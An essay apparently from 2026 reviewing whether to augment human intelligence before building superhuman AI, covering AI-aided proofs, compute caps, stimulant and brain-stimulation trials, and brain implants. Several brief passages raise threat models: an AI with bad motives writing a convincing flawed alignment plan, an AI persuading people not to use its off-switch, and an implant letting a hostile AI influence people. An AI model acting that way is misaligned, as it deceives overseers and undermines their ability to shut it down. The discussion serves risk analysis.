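Mathematics provides the best evidence for building safe AI first. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. OpenAI has also announced results on long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory. Generations of the best human mathematicians had failed to solve some of these problems, and AI supplied ideas they lacked. If alignment research is also short of ideas, it is fair to ask why anyone should spend decades raising smarter people to find them.

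The proofs also weaken one of Yudkowsky and Soares's objections, that an AI able to solve a problem the best humans can't is already smart enough to be dangerous. Claude helped solve such a problem in mathematics without causing a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that alignment is different, because to prevent minds from deceiving people and gaining power, an AI has to understand how they do it.

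But the Riemann proof was easier to trust than an alignment plan would be. Software checked it, so nobody has to read it through, and Claude's motives don't matter, since an invalid step would fail the check regardless. People do have to make sure that the theorem it proves is really the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is short and mathematicians have long agreed on it. Nobody knows how to write the corresponding statement for alignment, which would have to define, in a formal language, what it means for a system to keep doing what people want after it has become smarter than they are. Until somebody can do that, reviewers have to judge an AI's plan by whether they find it convincing, and an AI with bad motives could write a very convincing plan.

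Some narrower safety properties may be easier to define. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's Keep The Future Human, describes a research programme to build AI systems with mathematically proven properties, for example that a human can shut the system down. In 2025 researchers could prove only simple properties of quite short programs, but Aguirre expected AI to extend the method to much larger ones. The Riemann proof makes that more believable. However, an AI with a proven off-switch could still persuade people to leave it on.

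### AI as the inventor of augmentation

Yudkowsky's chapter also suggested that people could get both technologies by building AI first and then having it augment humans, which he compared to building a 747 and having it upgrade a bird. If a safe superintelligence already exists, it can provide augmentation, and nobody needs augmented people to make it safe.

A more modest version uses AI short of superintelligence. One reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview of augmentation methods was surprised that it didn't include handing the problem to an advanced near-future AI, which might speed up the other methods. The reply was that the research probably doesn't need AI and should start now, and that humans would still have plenty of it to do in any case. The reader answered that AI would speed up the same hard work, and that it would be clear in a few years how well this works.

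AI could shorten the laboratory work, but people augmented as embryos would still take years to grow up. A general AI that could invent a strong method of augmenting adults might be smart enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky supports narrow AI for biomedical research, which avoids that problem if narrow systems are good enough. Both sides could therefore use AI to develop augmentation, but only the AI-first plan requires a safe general AI before that work begins.

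### Slowing AI with people as they are

A third plan is to slow AI and let people of ordinary intelligence solve the problem. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, gave reasons for it in 2013 in quick notes on five ways augmentation might affect the chance of a safe AI.

| Possible effect of augmentation | Muehlhauser's judgement |
|---|---|
| It may be the only way to a safe AI, if that takes a large team with IQs above 200 while people at 130 to 170 can build an unsafe one | Doubtful |
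| Safety researchers could keep the method secret and get ahead of everyone else | Very hard, unless the method had a drawback, such as a 10% chance of cancer, that only the most devoted would accept |
| Wide use would speed up the economy and science in general | One of the two most important considerations, and probably bad for safety |
| People might become more rational and better at philosophy, so that more of them would see the danger | Probably not a large benefit |
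| AI development might depend more on its designers' understanding and less on hardware and accumulated knowledge | Probably true, but too small an effect to change the outcome |

The top row is close to Dai's argument that building safe AI takes smarter people than building unsafe AI. Muehlhauser thought that people with IQs of 130 to 170 could work out how to build a safe AI in 50 to 150 years, as long as they worked on the right problems and nobody was racing to build the easier, unsafe kind first. If they failed, he expected it to be because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill. This was his other main worry, and he wasn't confident that raising IQ above about 140 would help with it. He knew too many people with high IQs who would welcome an AI that just maximised a mathematical measure of complexity. He also cited research by the psychologist Keith Stanovich on how people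 can have a high IQ without being rational.

One reader thought Muehlhauser had asked the wrong question, because a team with IQs of 150 might well build a safe AI eventually but might also wrongly believe it had succeeded. A team with IQs of 200 might make that mistake less often. Another reader expected AGI within about a decade if the work got adequate resources, which would make a theory that took 50 years useless. That forecast was too early, but not by enough to allow the time Muehlhauser estimated, so building safe AI first would now require halting AI development for at least several decades.

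Some researchers hope that a shorter delay will be enough. 80,000 Hours' *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* (2026) is an interview with the chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation. Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two or three years. He says the companies' alignment plans might work, but he sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman. He wants to slow AI now and use the time for a much wider range of theoretical and experimental alignment research.

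Aguirre's essay has a more detailed plan for what governments should restrict. Aguirre defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is highly capable but also narrow. Aguirre calls such systems "Tool AI" and wants much more of them. To prevent the full combination, governments would take four measures:

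- Companies would have to report how much computing they use to train and run large models.
- No model could use more than 10^27 arithmetic operations in total, or run at more than 10^20 operations per second. The total was more than anyone had used to train an AI when Aguirre wrote.
- Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if nobody could show that they were at fault.
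- More capable systems would need licences, and the most capable would need guarantees of safety and control before development began.

A fixed cap on computing gets weaker as methods improve. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI followed the same trend, a system that needed about 100 times the permitted total would fit under the cap five years later (2.5^5 ≈ 98). Aguirre accepts that the caps may have to be tightened or replaced by other rules, and sees them mainly as a way to gain time and control.

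Keep The Future Human argues that tools could provide most of what people want from AI in the meantime. Physicists, for example, need better instruments more than they need an artificial colleague. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, used only about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as the language model GPT-4. Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI and that this is a real drawback, but argues that people can wait and still get nearly all the benefits, whereas a fatal mistake is permanent. This argument is convincing for a wait of a few years, but over Muehlhauser's 50 to 150 years, most people alive today would die before the benefits arrived.

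Yudkowsky answers the same worry by saying that a rushed superintelligence would kill the sick and dying along with everyone else. He would rather speed up gene therapy and cancer vaccines. He would also preserve the brains of people who die in the hope that later medicine can revive them, though nobody has yet revived anyone this way.

It may also be hard to keep tools from becoming general and autonomous. Aguirre concedes that developers who push hard on one of the three properties tend to raise the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. His safety programme also depends on progress in automated proof. The Riemann proof came from work with a general-purpose model, so it is unclear how much of the recent progress narrow tools could have made.

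Aguirre would let humanity decide later whether to build a controllable AGI, once it has a deep scientific understanding of AI and has held a worldwide discussion. The essay doesn't propose making people smarter first. It cites existing limits on human bioengineering and eugenics as evidence that humanity can limit AI too, and adds that armies have chosen not to create genetically engineered soldiers. Advocates of augmentation want to relax some of the restraint that Aguirre treats as a model for AI.

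They can still support the same halt and leave the argument about augmentation until later, as *If Anyone Builds It* proposes. But every year spent arguing before the research starts could make the halt a year longer. In a comment on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a person who works on gene editing still expects that if anyone solves alignment, it will be smart people working on it now, but thinks it would be a pity if the world got a pause and nobody had a plan for the time.

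## What drugs and brain stimulation do for healthy adults

Adults can already use drugs and brain stimulation, whereas children born from selected or edited embryos would need years to grow up. If drugs or stimulation made researchers much smarter, there would be little reason to wait for slower and riskier methods.

### Algernon's law

Evolution gives a general reason to expect little from drugs and brain stimulation. Benson-Tilsen calls it "Algernon's law", after Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery makes a mouse and then a man brilliant for a short time. If evolution could have made a change to the brain but didn't, the change probably doesn't help people leave more descendants, and may make them leave fewer. If intelligence itself helps people leave descendants, any change that raises it must either have some other drawback or be one that evolution couldn't make.

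For example, the brain already controls how much dopamine it releases. If more dopamine improved thinking and had no downsides, people whose genes gave them more would have had more children, and by now nearly everyone would have those genes. So a pill that simply raises dopamine probably makes something else worse.

Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg turned the same thought into a question for anyone who proposes an enhancement: why haven't people already evolved to be that way? They called this the "evolutionary optimality challenge" and accepted several kinds of answer. Conditions may have changed. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce but isn't where food is plentiful. People may also want things that evolution doesn't select for, so a mathematician might accept lower fertility in exchange for proving better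 theorems. Or evolution may have been unable to produce the change, because the necessary materials weren't available, because every small step towards the improvement would have been harmful, or because there hasn't been enough time.

One reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview stresses that evolution had too little time. If people were in an arms race to outwit one another, intelligence may still have been rising, with further gains that evolution hadn't yet reached.

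Algernon's law is therefore only a rule of thumb. By this rule, drugs and brain stimulation should mostly help people whose brains are working below their usual level, while a healthy, rested person who gains in one ability will tend to lose in another.

### How the drugs work

Brain cells communicate by releasing chemicals into the narrow gaps between them, then pump the chemicals back for reuse. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) explains how three prescription drugs change this process. Methylphenidate, a treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) sold as Ritalin, blocks the pump that removes dopamine and, more weakly, the one that removes norepinephrine. Both chemicals affect motivation and wakefulness. Dextroamphetamine does the same and also makes cells release more dopamine. Modafinil, a treatment for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, affects both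 chemicals and several others, and researchers have found its action much harder to work out.

Caffeine blocks the receptors for adenosine, a chemical that builds up while a person is awake and makes them sleepy. A person who drinks coffee therefore feels less tired but still needs the sleep.

Recent brain scans suggest that the prescription stimulants mainly make people more awake and more willing to work (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025, *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*). *Methamphetamine modulates functional connectivity signatures of sustained attention and arousal* reports changes in a network linked to sustained attention, which partly contradicts this finding. But that network overlaps with the one for arousal, so the two results may conflict less than they appear.

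In *Methylphenidate reorganizes cortical hierarchy through dopaminergic modulation*, Tomasi, Manza and colleagues (2025) gave healthy adults 60 mg of methylphenidate in two placebo-controlled experiments, one with 38 people and the other with 20. The drug made the brain's sensory areas less distinct from its association areas, which combine information from different sources. Researchers usually link a sharper distinction to better thinking, so one would not expect this change from a drug that makes people smarter.

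A drug can raise a person's output by making dull work more appealing. *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”* describes research by Volkow and colleagues in which methylphenidate increased students' interest in monotonous tasks such as math exercises. A student who takes it may well get more done without being able to solve harder problems.

### What the drug trials found

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 47 studies of modafinil, methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine. The participants were healthy adults, mostly in their twenties, who had not gone without sleep. Each took a single dose or a placebo before doing mental tests. Each effect is the difference between the average scores on drug and placebo, divided by the SD of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate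 one and 0.8 a large one. Results in bold are statistically significant.

| Ability | Modafinil | Methylphenidate | Dextroamphetamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests together | **0.12** | **0.21** | 0.21 |
| Recall | 0.09 | **0.43** | −0.10 |
| Sustained attention | −0.13 | **0.42** | 1.08 |
| Resisting an automatic response | 0.27 | **0.27** | 0.21 |
| Updating what one holds in memory | **0.28** | 0.06 | 0.03 |
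| Spatial working memory | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Selective attention | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Switching between tasks | −0.02 | 0.02 | One study only |

An effect of 0.21 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th on the task tested. A further test placed modafinil's effect below 0.2, the smallest effect the researchers considered meaningful. The two large estimates for dextroamphetamine are very uncertain. For example, the 1.08 for sustained attention comes from three studies, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.40 to 2.55.

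The true averages may be even lower, because Roberts and colleagues had to leave out 22 papers whose authors had not supplied the necessary figures, and many of those papers reported no effect.

Methylphenidate's effect on recall is the best result in the table, and it could matter to a student before an exam. *The impact of neuroscience on society* adds that stimulants help learning mainly when researchers test people after a delay, which suggests that the drugs strengthen memory storage. But better recall isn't the same as understanding an unsolved problem, and the analysis has no category for general reasoning.

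Bowman and colleagues tested something closer to that with the knapsack problem, in which a person has to pack the most valuable combination of items that stays within a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kg and the items are a 6 kg lamp worth $90 and two 5 kg radios worth $70 each. The obvious method is to start with the item worth the most per kilogram. That is the lamp, but then neither radio fits and the total is $90. The best answer is to pack both radios, for $140. The experiment used up to 12 items, which can be combined in 4,096 ways (2^12), so people need a systematic approach.

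Forty volunteers aged 18 to 35 came to four sessions at least a week apart. They took something different at each session: 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. Neither they nor the staff knew which. At each session they tried eight knapsack problems twice.

Participants found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that, but the average value of the items they packed fell slightly. They also worked much harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo. On methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine, they moved items in or out of the knapsack six or seven more times per problem than on placebo. Modafinil's effects on effort were smaller and not statistically significant.

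All three drugs reduced the average value gained per move by about as much as making a problem 1.5 points harder on a scale from 0 to 4. The first full knapsack tried by people on the drugs also had less in common with the best one, which suggests that they were packing more at random. They had become more persistent but less methodical, which is the kind of trade-off that Algernon's law predicts. The study used one type of puzzle and tested first-time users on fairly high doses, so it doesn't show that stimulants make everyone worse at hard problems.

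*Enhancement stimulants* describes a placebo-controlled trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts. The trial had enough participants to detect medium-sized effects, but found none on numerous measures of executive function (the control of attention and action), memory and creativity.

Stimulants help tired people more than rested people. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* reports that amphetamines and methylphenidate increase alertness and shorten reaction times, especially after lost sleep, and that any memory gains may result from greater alertness. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy* reports that caffeine improved sleep-deprived military personnel's performance on tasks such as logical reasoning and learning by 0.54 SD compared with a placebo. This is larger than any significant effect in the table above, but much of it probably comes from bringing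 people back towards their rested performance.

Results on caffeine's other benefits are less consistent. *Caffeine and taurine* found a credible benefit to thinking only when the two were taken together, at 0.53 SD. Its predicted range for a new study is −0.78 to 1.78, so a new study could plausibly find that the mixture makes thinking worse. *Pills or Push-Ups?* compared caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil with computer training, exercise and sleep, and concluded that the drugs are no more effective.

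### Currents, magnets and sound

The simplest form of transcranial stimulation, direct current stimulation, sends a weak, steady current between electrodes on the scalp. This slightly shifts the voltage of the brain cells underneath, which should make them more or less likely to fire. Alternating current stimulation uses a current that rises and falls at a chosen frequency, intended to make the brain's own rhythms synchronize with it.

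Random noise stimulation changes frequency continually and unpredictably. It may work through stochastic resonance, in which a little noise makes a faint signal easier to detect. When a signal is slightly too weak to make a cell fire, the noise may push the cell over its threshold.

In magnetic stimulation, a coil near the head produces a rapidly changing magnetic field, which creates a current strong enough to make brain cells fire. Focused ultrasound uses sound waves instead and can reach small areas deep in the brain. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview thinks people have hardly explored ultrasound's potential for enhancement. None of these methods needs surgery, unlike implanted electrodes.

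Direct current stimulation has had the most discouraging results. *Quantitative Review Finds No Evidence of Cognitive Effects in Healthy Populations* (Horvath, Forte and Carter, 2015) pooled studies in which healthy adults aged 18 to 50 had a single session. It included every measure of thinking that at least two research groups had used, and found no reliable effect on any type of task, including language and memory, whichever area of the brain was stimulated. A second review by Horvath and colleagues, summarised in *Transcranial direct current stimulation*, looked at physical changes in the brain and body and found that the current reliably affected only muscle twitches.

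Critics thought the first review left out too many studies and combined others that didn't belong together. A researcher quoted in BPS Research Digest suspected that these choices had hidden some real effects, and expected better targeting to make direct current stimulation a standard tool of neuroscience. The review also could not establish whether repeated sessions work.

Later trials have mostly supported Horvath's conclusion. Arar, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce reports that a session of direct current improves memory at certain times of day. Their trial, also described in *Prefrontal tDCS fails to modulate memory retrieval in younger and older adults*, compared real with sham stimulation in 150 younger and 91 older people. In the sham, people wear the electrodes but receive no effective current. Neither the current nor the time of day affected memory. Jiang, Jones and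 von Bastian also failed to reproduce a prominent positive result in *TDCS over PPC or DLPFC does not improve visual working memory capacity*.

*Efficacy of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS) on Cognition, Anxiety, and Mobility* tested two months of twice-weekly direct current stimulation on older people. The 42 participants were divided among real stimulation, sham stimulation and crossword puzzles. Scores improved by about the same amount in all three groups, so the improvement probably came from taking the tests again rather than from the current.

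### Memory in older adults

The most impressive results come from alternating current. Grover, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Long-lasting, dissociable improvements in working memory and long-term memory in older adults*, studied 150 people aged 65 to 88 in three experiments. In the first, they gave 60 people 20 minutes of real or sham stimulation a day for four days. In each session, participants heard five lists of 20 words and recalled as many as they could after each list. By then, words from the start of the list have usually passed into long-term memory, while words from the end are still in working memory, which holds the few things a person is thinking about now.

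Stimulating the front of the brain at 60 cycles a second improved recall of the early words from the second day on. Stimulating an area further back at 4 cycles a second improved recall of the last words from the third day on. On day 4, the first group was 1.07 SD ahead of the sham group on the early words, and the second group was 1.47 SD ahead on the last words. Both groups still had an advantage a month later, and it was 0.75 SD for the early words.

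Grover and colleagues then swapped the two frequencies in another 60 people and found no benefit, which makes a placebo effect an unlikely explanation for the first result. In a third experiment, they repeated the two successful treatments for three days in 30 new people, but in the same laboratory and without a sham group, so it was a weaker test than the first.

The effect sizes are uncertain because each group had only 20 people. In a simple comparison between two groups of this size, a difference must be at least about 0.64 SD to be statistically significant. If the true benefit were 0.3 SD, most trials this small would not detect it, and those that did would overestimate it at least twofold. Finding out how much of the gain is real would require a much larger trial by another laboratory.

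Several groups have tried related methods, with mixed results:

- In *Boosting working memory in the elderly*, older adults who had repeated sessions gradually pulled ahead of the sham group in working memory, with the largest difference at session 10.
- In *Dual-site theta stimulation modulates connectivity, but not sequence memory in older adults*, people remembered 71.8% or 70.6% of items correctly with two versions of real stimulation and 70.9% with sham.
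- Raviv, Mashal and Meiron (2025), in *Long-term effects of bifrontal transcranial alternating current stimulation on verbal working memory*, gave 30 healthy adults five sessions of real or sham stimulation. The stimulated group had better working memory four weeks later but not immediately afterwards, which is an odd pattern for a direct effect of the current.
- Rosato, Sala and colleagues (2025), in *Repetitive Gamma-tACS Improves the Reaction Times of Healthy Young Adults*, found that three sessions made young adults faster at a working-memory task. They had 35 participants and a sham group.
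- Murray, Graham and colleagues (2023), in *Theta tACS impairs episodic memory more than tDCS*, tested 42 healthy adults, mostly young, who learned lists of words less well with alternating current.

These studies mean that a person can't expect a benefit from alternating current in general. They don't refute Grover and colleagues, because the frequencies, brain areas and tasks all differ.

Researchers have also combined alternating current with magnetic stimulation. In *Dual transcranial electromagnetic stimulation of the precuneus boosts human long-term memory*, ten people scored 23.3% on a recall test a week after the combination, and 14.2% a week after magnetic stimulation with sham current. The gain is large, but ten people are too few to estimate it well.

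### Noise stimulation and arithmetic

Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation*, tested whether random noise stimulation of the brain could help people learn mathematics. They trained 72 healthy young adults for 30 minutes a day over five days. A third received noise stimulation over the front of the brain, a third received it further back, and a third received sham stimulation. Participants learned a procedure for calculating answers in one type of exercise and memorised answers without knowing the procedure in the other.

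Stimulation at the front of the head made people faster at the calculations but did not reliably help them memorise. In the fitted model, they started about half a second faster than the sham group, which took about three seconds per problem. This advantage then shrank by about 0.08 seconds a day, although the trend was not quite statistically significant. The current may therefore have done more to speed people up from the start than to help them learn.

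The researchers found no evidence that stimulation improved working memory, and they suspect that it helped people sustain their attention. They didn't test how long the benefit lasted after the five days. An earlier experiment with the same exercises had found gains in both calculation and memorising, and this one reproduced only half of that result.

### Which abilities improved

Caffeine and prescription stimulants make people more alert, especially when they are short of sleep. Some treatments also improve people's performance on a particular task, such as recalling word lists or doing a type of arithmetic they have practised. But no trial described here has shown a lasting gain in general intelligence.

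To show such a gain, researchers would have to test people on a wide range of tasks they had not practised, compare them with people given a convincing sham treatment, and test them again long after the treatment ended. A higher score on one part of an IQ test would not be enough, because a drug that improves recall, for example, would raise the memory score, and therefore the total, even if the person reasoned no better.

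Jones, Stephens and colleagues (2015), in *Longitudinal Neurostimulation in Older Adults Improves Working Memory*, explain that working memory exercises usually bring temporary gains on the trained tasks and very little improvement on others. They combined the exercises with direct current stimulation of the brain, hoping to improve on those results.

School is a partial exception. Benson-Tilsen accepts that education raises IQ scores but thinks it is unclear how general or lasting the effect is. Removing lead from water and adding iodine to salt also protect children's intelligence, and Benson-Tilsen strongly favours both. But a country can do each only once, and neither makes the smartest people smarter.

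### Whether low performers gain most

Several of these studies suggest that people who start lowest gain the most. A common explanation for the stimulants is that thinking works best with a moderate amount of dopamine and norepinephrine. The drug helps a person who has too little, but gives too much to a person who already has the right amount. This would also explain why the average effects in the analysis by Roberts and colleagues are so small, because they would combine people who improved with people who got worse.

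Bowman and colleagues found that people who gained more value per move than average on the knapsack problems after a placebo tended to gain less than average on each of the drugs, and vice versa. Luck could explain some of this change, because people who score badly one day tend to score better the next. But luck would normally only narrow the gap between strong and weak performers, not put the weak ones ahead. The below-average performers seem to have improved simply by spending more time on the problems.

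In the study by Grover and colleagues, people with lower general cognitive function had larger and longer-lasting gains in memory. The researchers measured cognitive function with a separate screening test, so recovery from a bad first day on the word lists can't fully explain the result. Doctors use that test to look for signs of dementia, and it can't distinguish a good scientist from a brilliant one. Most of the groups averaged around 26 out of 30 on it.

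Noise stimulation mainly helped people with weaker connections between the front and back of the brain, who would therefore have learned the calculations more slowly without it. They caught up with or overtook people with stronger connections. The result held when Zacharopoulos and colleagues accounted for earlier mathematical ability, so the people who benefited were not simply those who were worse at mathematics.

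There is fairly good evidence that benefits depend on a person's starting point, and weaker evidence that low general ability predicts larger benefits. Larger gains for people who start lower would make cheap enhancement look fairer, but less useful for a plan that relies on the very best thinkers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug raises average ability by 0.2 SD but also brings everyone 10% closer to the average. Someone at the average gains 0.2 SD, someone at +2 SD gains nothing, and someone at +4 SD drops to +3.8. The population's average still rises, but the number of people above +4 SD falls by about 60%.

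### Whether small gains are worth pursuing

Even a small gain could matter if it reached the people at the top. In Benson-Tilsen's example, a method adds 0.5 SD for a random 10% of the population. Users who would have been at +3.5 SD, a level about 1 person in 4,300 reaches, now reach an IQ of 160, which normally 1 in 32,000 reaches. Scores of 160 and above therefore become about 7.3 times as common among users. The other 90% of the population doesn't change, so the total number of people with such scores is multiplied by 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7.3, or about 1.6.

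In a world of 8 billion people, that would add about 160,000 people to the 250,000 who already score 160 or higher. But it would take 800 million users, or about 5,000 for each person added. With a method that adds 3 SDs, 1 user in 6 would reach 160.

The drugs in the trials would do far less than even the weak method. If 10% of the population took methylphenidate, scores of 160 would become only about 1.14 times as common. That estimate assumes that the drug's overall effect of 0.21 SD is a gain in general intelligence and that the smartest people get the full benefit. The evidence supports neither assumption, and the gain would last only as long as each dose.

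Benson-Tilsen concludes that most new research should aim at methods that could add well over 2 SDs. One reason is that extra intelligence may be worth more the higher a person starts, so raising someone's IQ from 130 to 160 would do more for the world than raising it from 100 to 130. Benson-Tilsen marks this claim as needing a citation, but it is plausible for problems that only a few people can solve, and advocates of augmentation see alignment as one of these.

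Benson-Tilsen argues that weak methods aren't much easier to develop than strong ones, because the hardest step is finding out which changes to the brain raise general intelligence at all. Anyone who has done that can probably make the change larger. A weak method that can't be strengthened, such as a stimulant, usually does something other than raise general intelligence. Higher doses stop helping after a point, and a second drug that acts on the same system adds little. Researchers also learn very little from such methods about how to build a strong one.

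Methods with small effects are also hard to test, because the gains are easy to confuse with the effects of practice, and people who experiment on themselves may want to believe that they have improved. Even a method that works may not be widely used. Good sleep helps people think, yet a quarter or more of American adults sleep badly. Many people would probably not use a brain stimulator either if it took 40 minutes a day.

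One reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview tests their own reasoning several times a day and compares the results with their habits. This reader would rather start with easy gains and use them to pursue harder ones, which is close to Engelbart's strategy. Benson-Tilsen replied that the way to make very smart people is to work directly on the science that would do it. If only five people are working on strong methods, it makes little sense for one of them to stop and persuade the other four to try a supplement. If fifteen people were working on them, a sixteenth might reasonably look for weaker methods.

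Benson-Tilsen isn't very confident of this conclusion and calls the distinction between weak and strong methods muddled. General intelligence may depend on many parts of the brain that each need a slight adjustment. If so, the effects of several treatments that act in different ways could add up. The drug and stimulation trials described here mostly tested one treatment at a time, so they provide little evidence about combinations. A weak method that clearly worked could also attract money and talent to stronger ones. Researchers could start using it themselves straight away, which they couldn't do with embryo methods.

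## Brain-computer interfaces and the plan to keep pace with AI

Drugs and brain stimulation are meant to get more out of the brain as it is, while a brain-computer interface connects it to a machine. The technology's best-known backers hope it will do far more than sharpen recall. They want to connect people to AI as it improves, so that people gain whatever abilities the machines gain, rather than hold AI back until people are smarter.

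### The case for merging

People in Silicon Valley talk about "the Merge", which Vance's *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE magazine, defines as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, argues for merging on the basis of bandwidth, the amount of information a channel carries each second. People take in a screen of text quickly but have to reply with their fingers or voice, and Musk thinks this slow output will prevent them from keeping up with AI. In 2024 he predicted that Neuralink would start "vastly exceeding the world record by orders of magnitude", according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*.

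The inventor Ray Kurzweil similarly complains that smartphones slow people's access to AI because they are separate devices, and he wants to merge them with the brain (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). He now advises Subsense, a startup that wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose and wear a cap. Magnetic coils in the cap would use the particles to read and stimulate neurons. Subsense is still experimenting on mice, and the cap it displayed in September was a mock-up.

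Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, bases his case for merging with AI on the risk of conflict rather than on bandwidth. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he wrote that two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he saw was that humans would serve as a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. He used the term "merge" loosely, to include electrodes or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. He thought phones and social media had already started the process.

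Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, which announced $252 million in funding from OpenAI and others in January 2026. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, told Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that he considers such a device as important as AGI, because it would help people use AI to imagine and understand more.

Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, and predicts that humanity will accept the risks of AI instead. It lists a faster fusion of people and machines among the breakthroughs that might keep humans in control. This is nearly the opposite of the plan to slow AI first.

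Merging with AI would prevent the conflict Altman describes only if it gave both sides the same goals, and nobody has explained how electrodes would do that. Two parties with a fast link can still want different things, and a link that writes to the brain would give a hostile AI a new way to influence people.

### How an implant reads and writes

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, which an electrode can detect if it is close enough. When a person tries to move, cells in the motor cortex fire in a pattern that depends on the movement, and they often keep doing so after an injury or disease has cut the brain off from the muscles. Engineers record these signals while the person attempts a series of known movements, then train a program called a decoder to infer the intended movement from the signals.

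Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe a speech decoder used by a man in his forties with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which has paralysed him and made his speech very hard to understand. Surgeons put four grids of 64 electrodes each into the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which English sound he is attempting. A language model then picks the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

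The language model lets the system cope with noisy signals, but it also produces fluent mistakes. One sentence that the man rated "mostly correct" came out as "he was also creating a video game for killer whales".

An implant writes to the brain by passing small pulses of current through an electrode, which makes the neurons around it fire. If the electrode is in the area of the cortex that handles touch, the person feels something on the skin. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) describes five people who received more than 170 million such pulses over 2 to 10 years. On 53 occasions a sensation continued after the pulses had stopped, once for about nine and a half minutes, but none was painful. The current needed to produce a sensation rose slowly over the years.

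Touch is a convenient place to start because neuroscientists have mapped which patch of cortex corresponds to which part of the hand. They have no such map for beliefs or skills.

### What implants can do in late 2026

Neuralink had 12 participants in September 2025 and 21 by January 2026, Reuters reports. In November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let it begin a pivotal trial, the large study a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink had worked with more than 30 people by then. The implant is still experimental in the United States. China may have gone further. Live in the Future reports that in March the Chinese regulator approved an implant from Neuracle Technology for sale, for use in adults with spinal cord injuries in the neck.

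A robot sews Neuralink's fine threads into the cortex. McGill's *2026 Annual Report* puts the number of electrodes at 1,024 and describes company plans for more than 25,000 by 2028. Popular Science reports that only 10 to 15% of the electrodes functioned in the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, and 39% in the second. Arbaugh could still control a cursor well, so this evidently doesn't take many electrodes.

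Synchron's Stentrode, a mesh tube with 16 electrodes, is implanted without opening the skull and sits in a large vein next to the motor cortex. *Endovascular approaches to neural interfacing*, a 2026 review, reports that in the device's first human trial, researchers could tell apart five to seven attempted movements in each of four patients. The patients used these signals together with eye tracking to send emails and do their banking. A second trial is under way in the United States.

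The man with the speech implant has used it at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, and he has kept a full-time job. He communicated at an average of 56 words per minute and rated 92% of his sentences at least mostly correct, including those he had fixed himself. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, he reached about 31 words per minute when he tried to speak aloud, and the system got more than 99% of the words right. When he mouthed the words silently, he reached 50 words per minute, with 96.5% correct. Another implant from the same research programme, BrainGate, decodes attempted finger movements on an imaginary keyboard. One user typed 22 words per minute with it, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

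The risks look acceptable for people who have lost the ability to speak or move. Xing and colleagues report that 14 people in BrainGate's trials between 2004 and 2021 had their implants for an average of 872 days. Researchers recorded 68 device-related problems. Six were serious, and about half involved irritated skin where the connector passed through the scalp. Two participants with earlier brain injuries had seizures four days after surgery, while they were not taking anti-seizure medicine. Synchron's four patients had only mild problems, such as bruising. Neuralink reported no serious events caused by its device as of January, according to Tech Digest's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Hits 21 Patients as Brain Implant Trials Scale Up*. But a healthy researcher has less reason to accept the risks of brain surgery, because they can already use a keyboard.

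None of these trials tested whether the implant made anyone better at reasoning. They were designed to restore communication and control, and the best results bring a paralysed person close to what healthy people can do with their hands and mouths.

### Ten bits per second

Musk's argument assumes that people have much more information to send than they can type or tap. Zheng and Meister (2024) give a reason to doubt this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in at least a billion. They consider the gap unexplained and ask why the brain needs billions of neurons to process so little.

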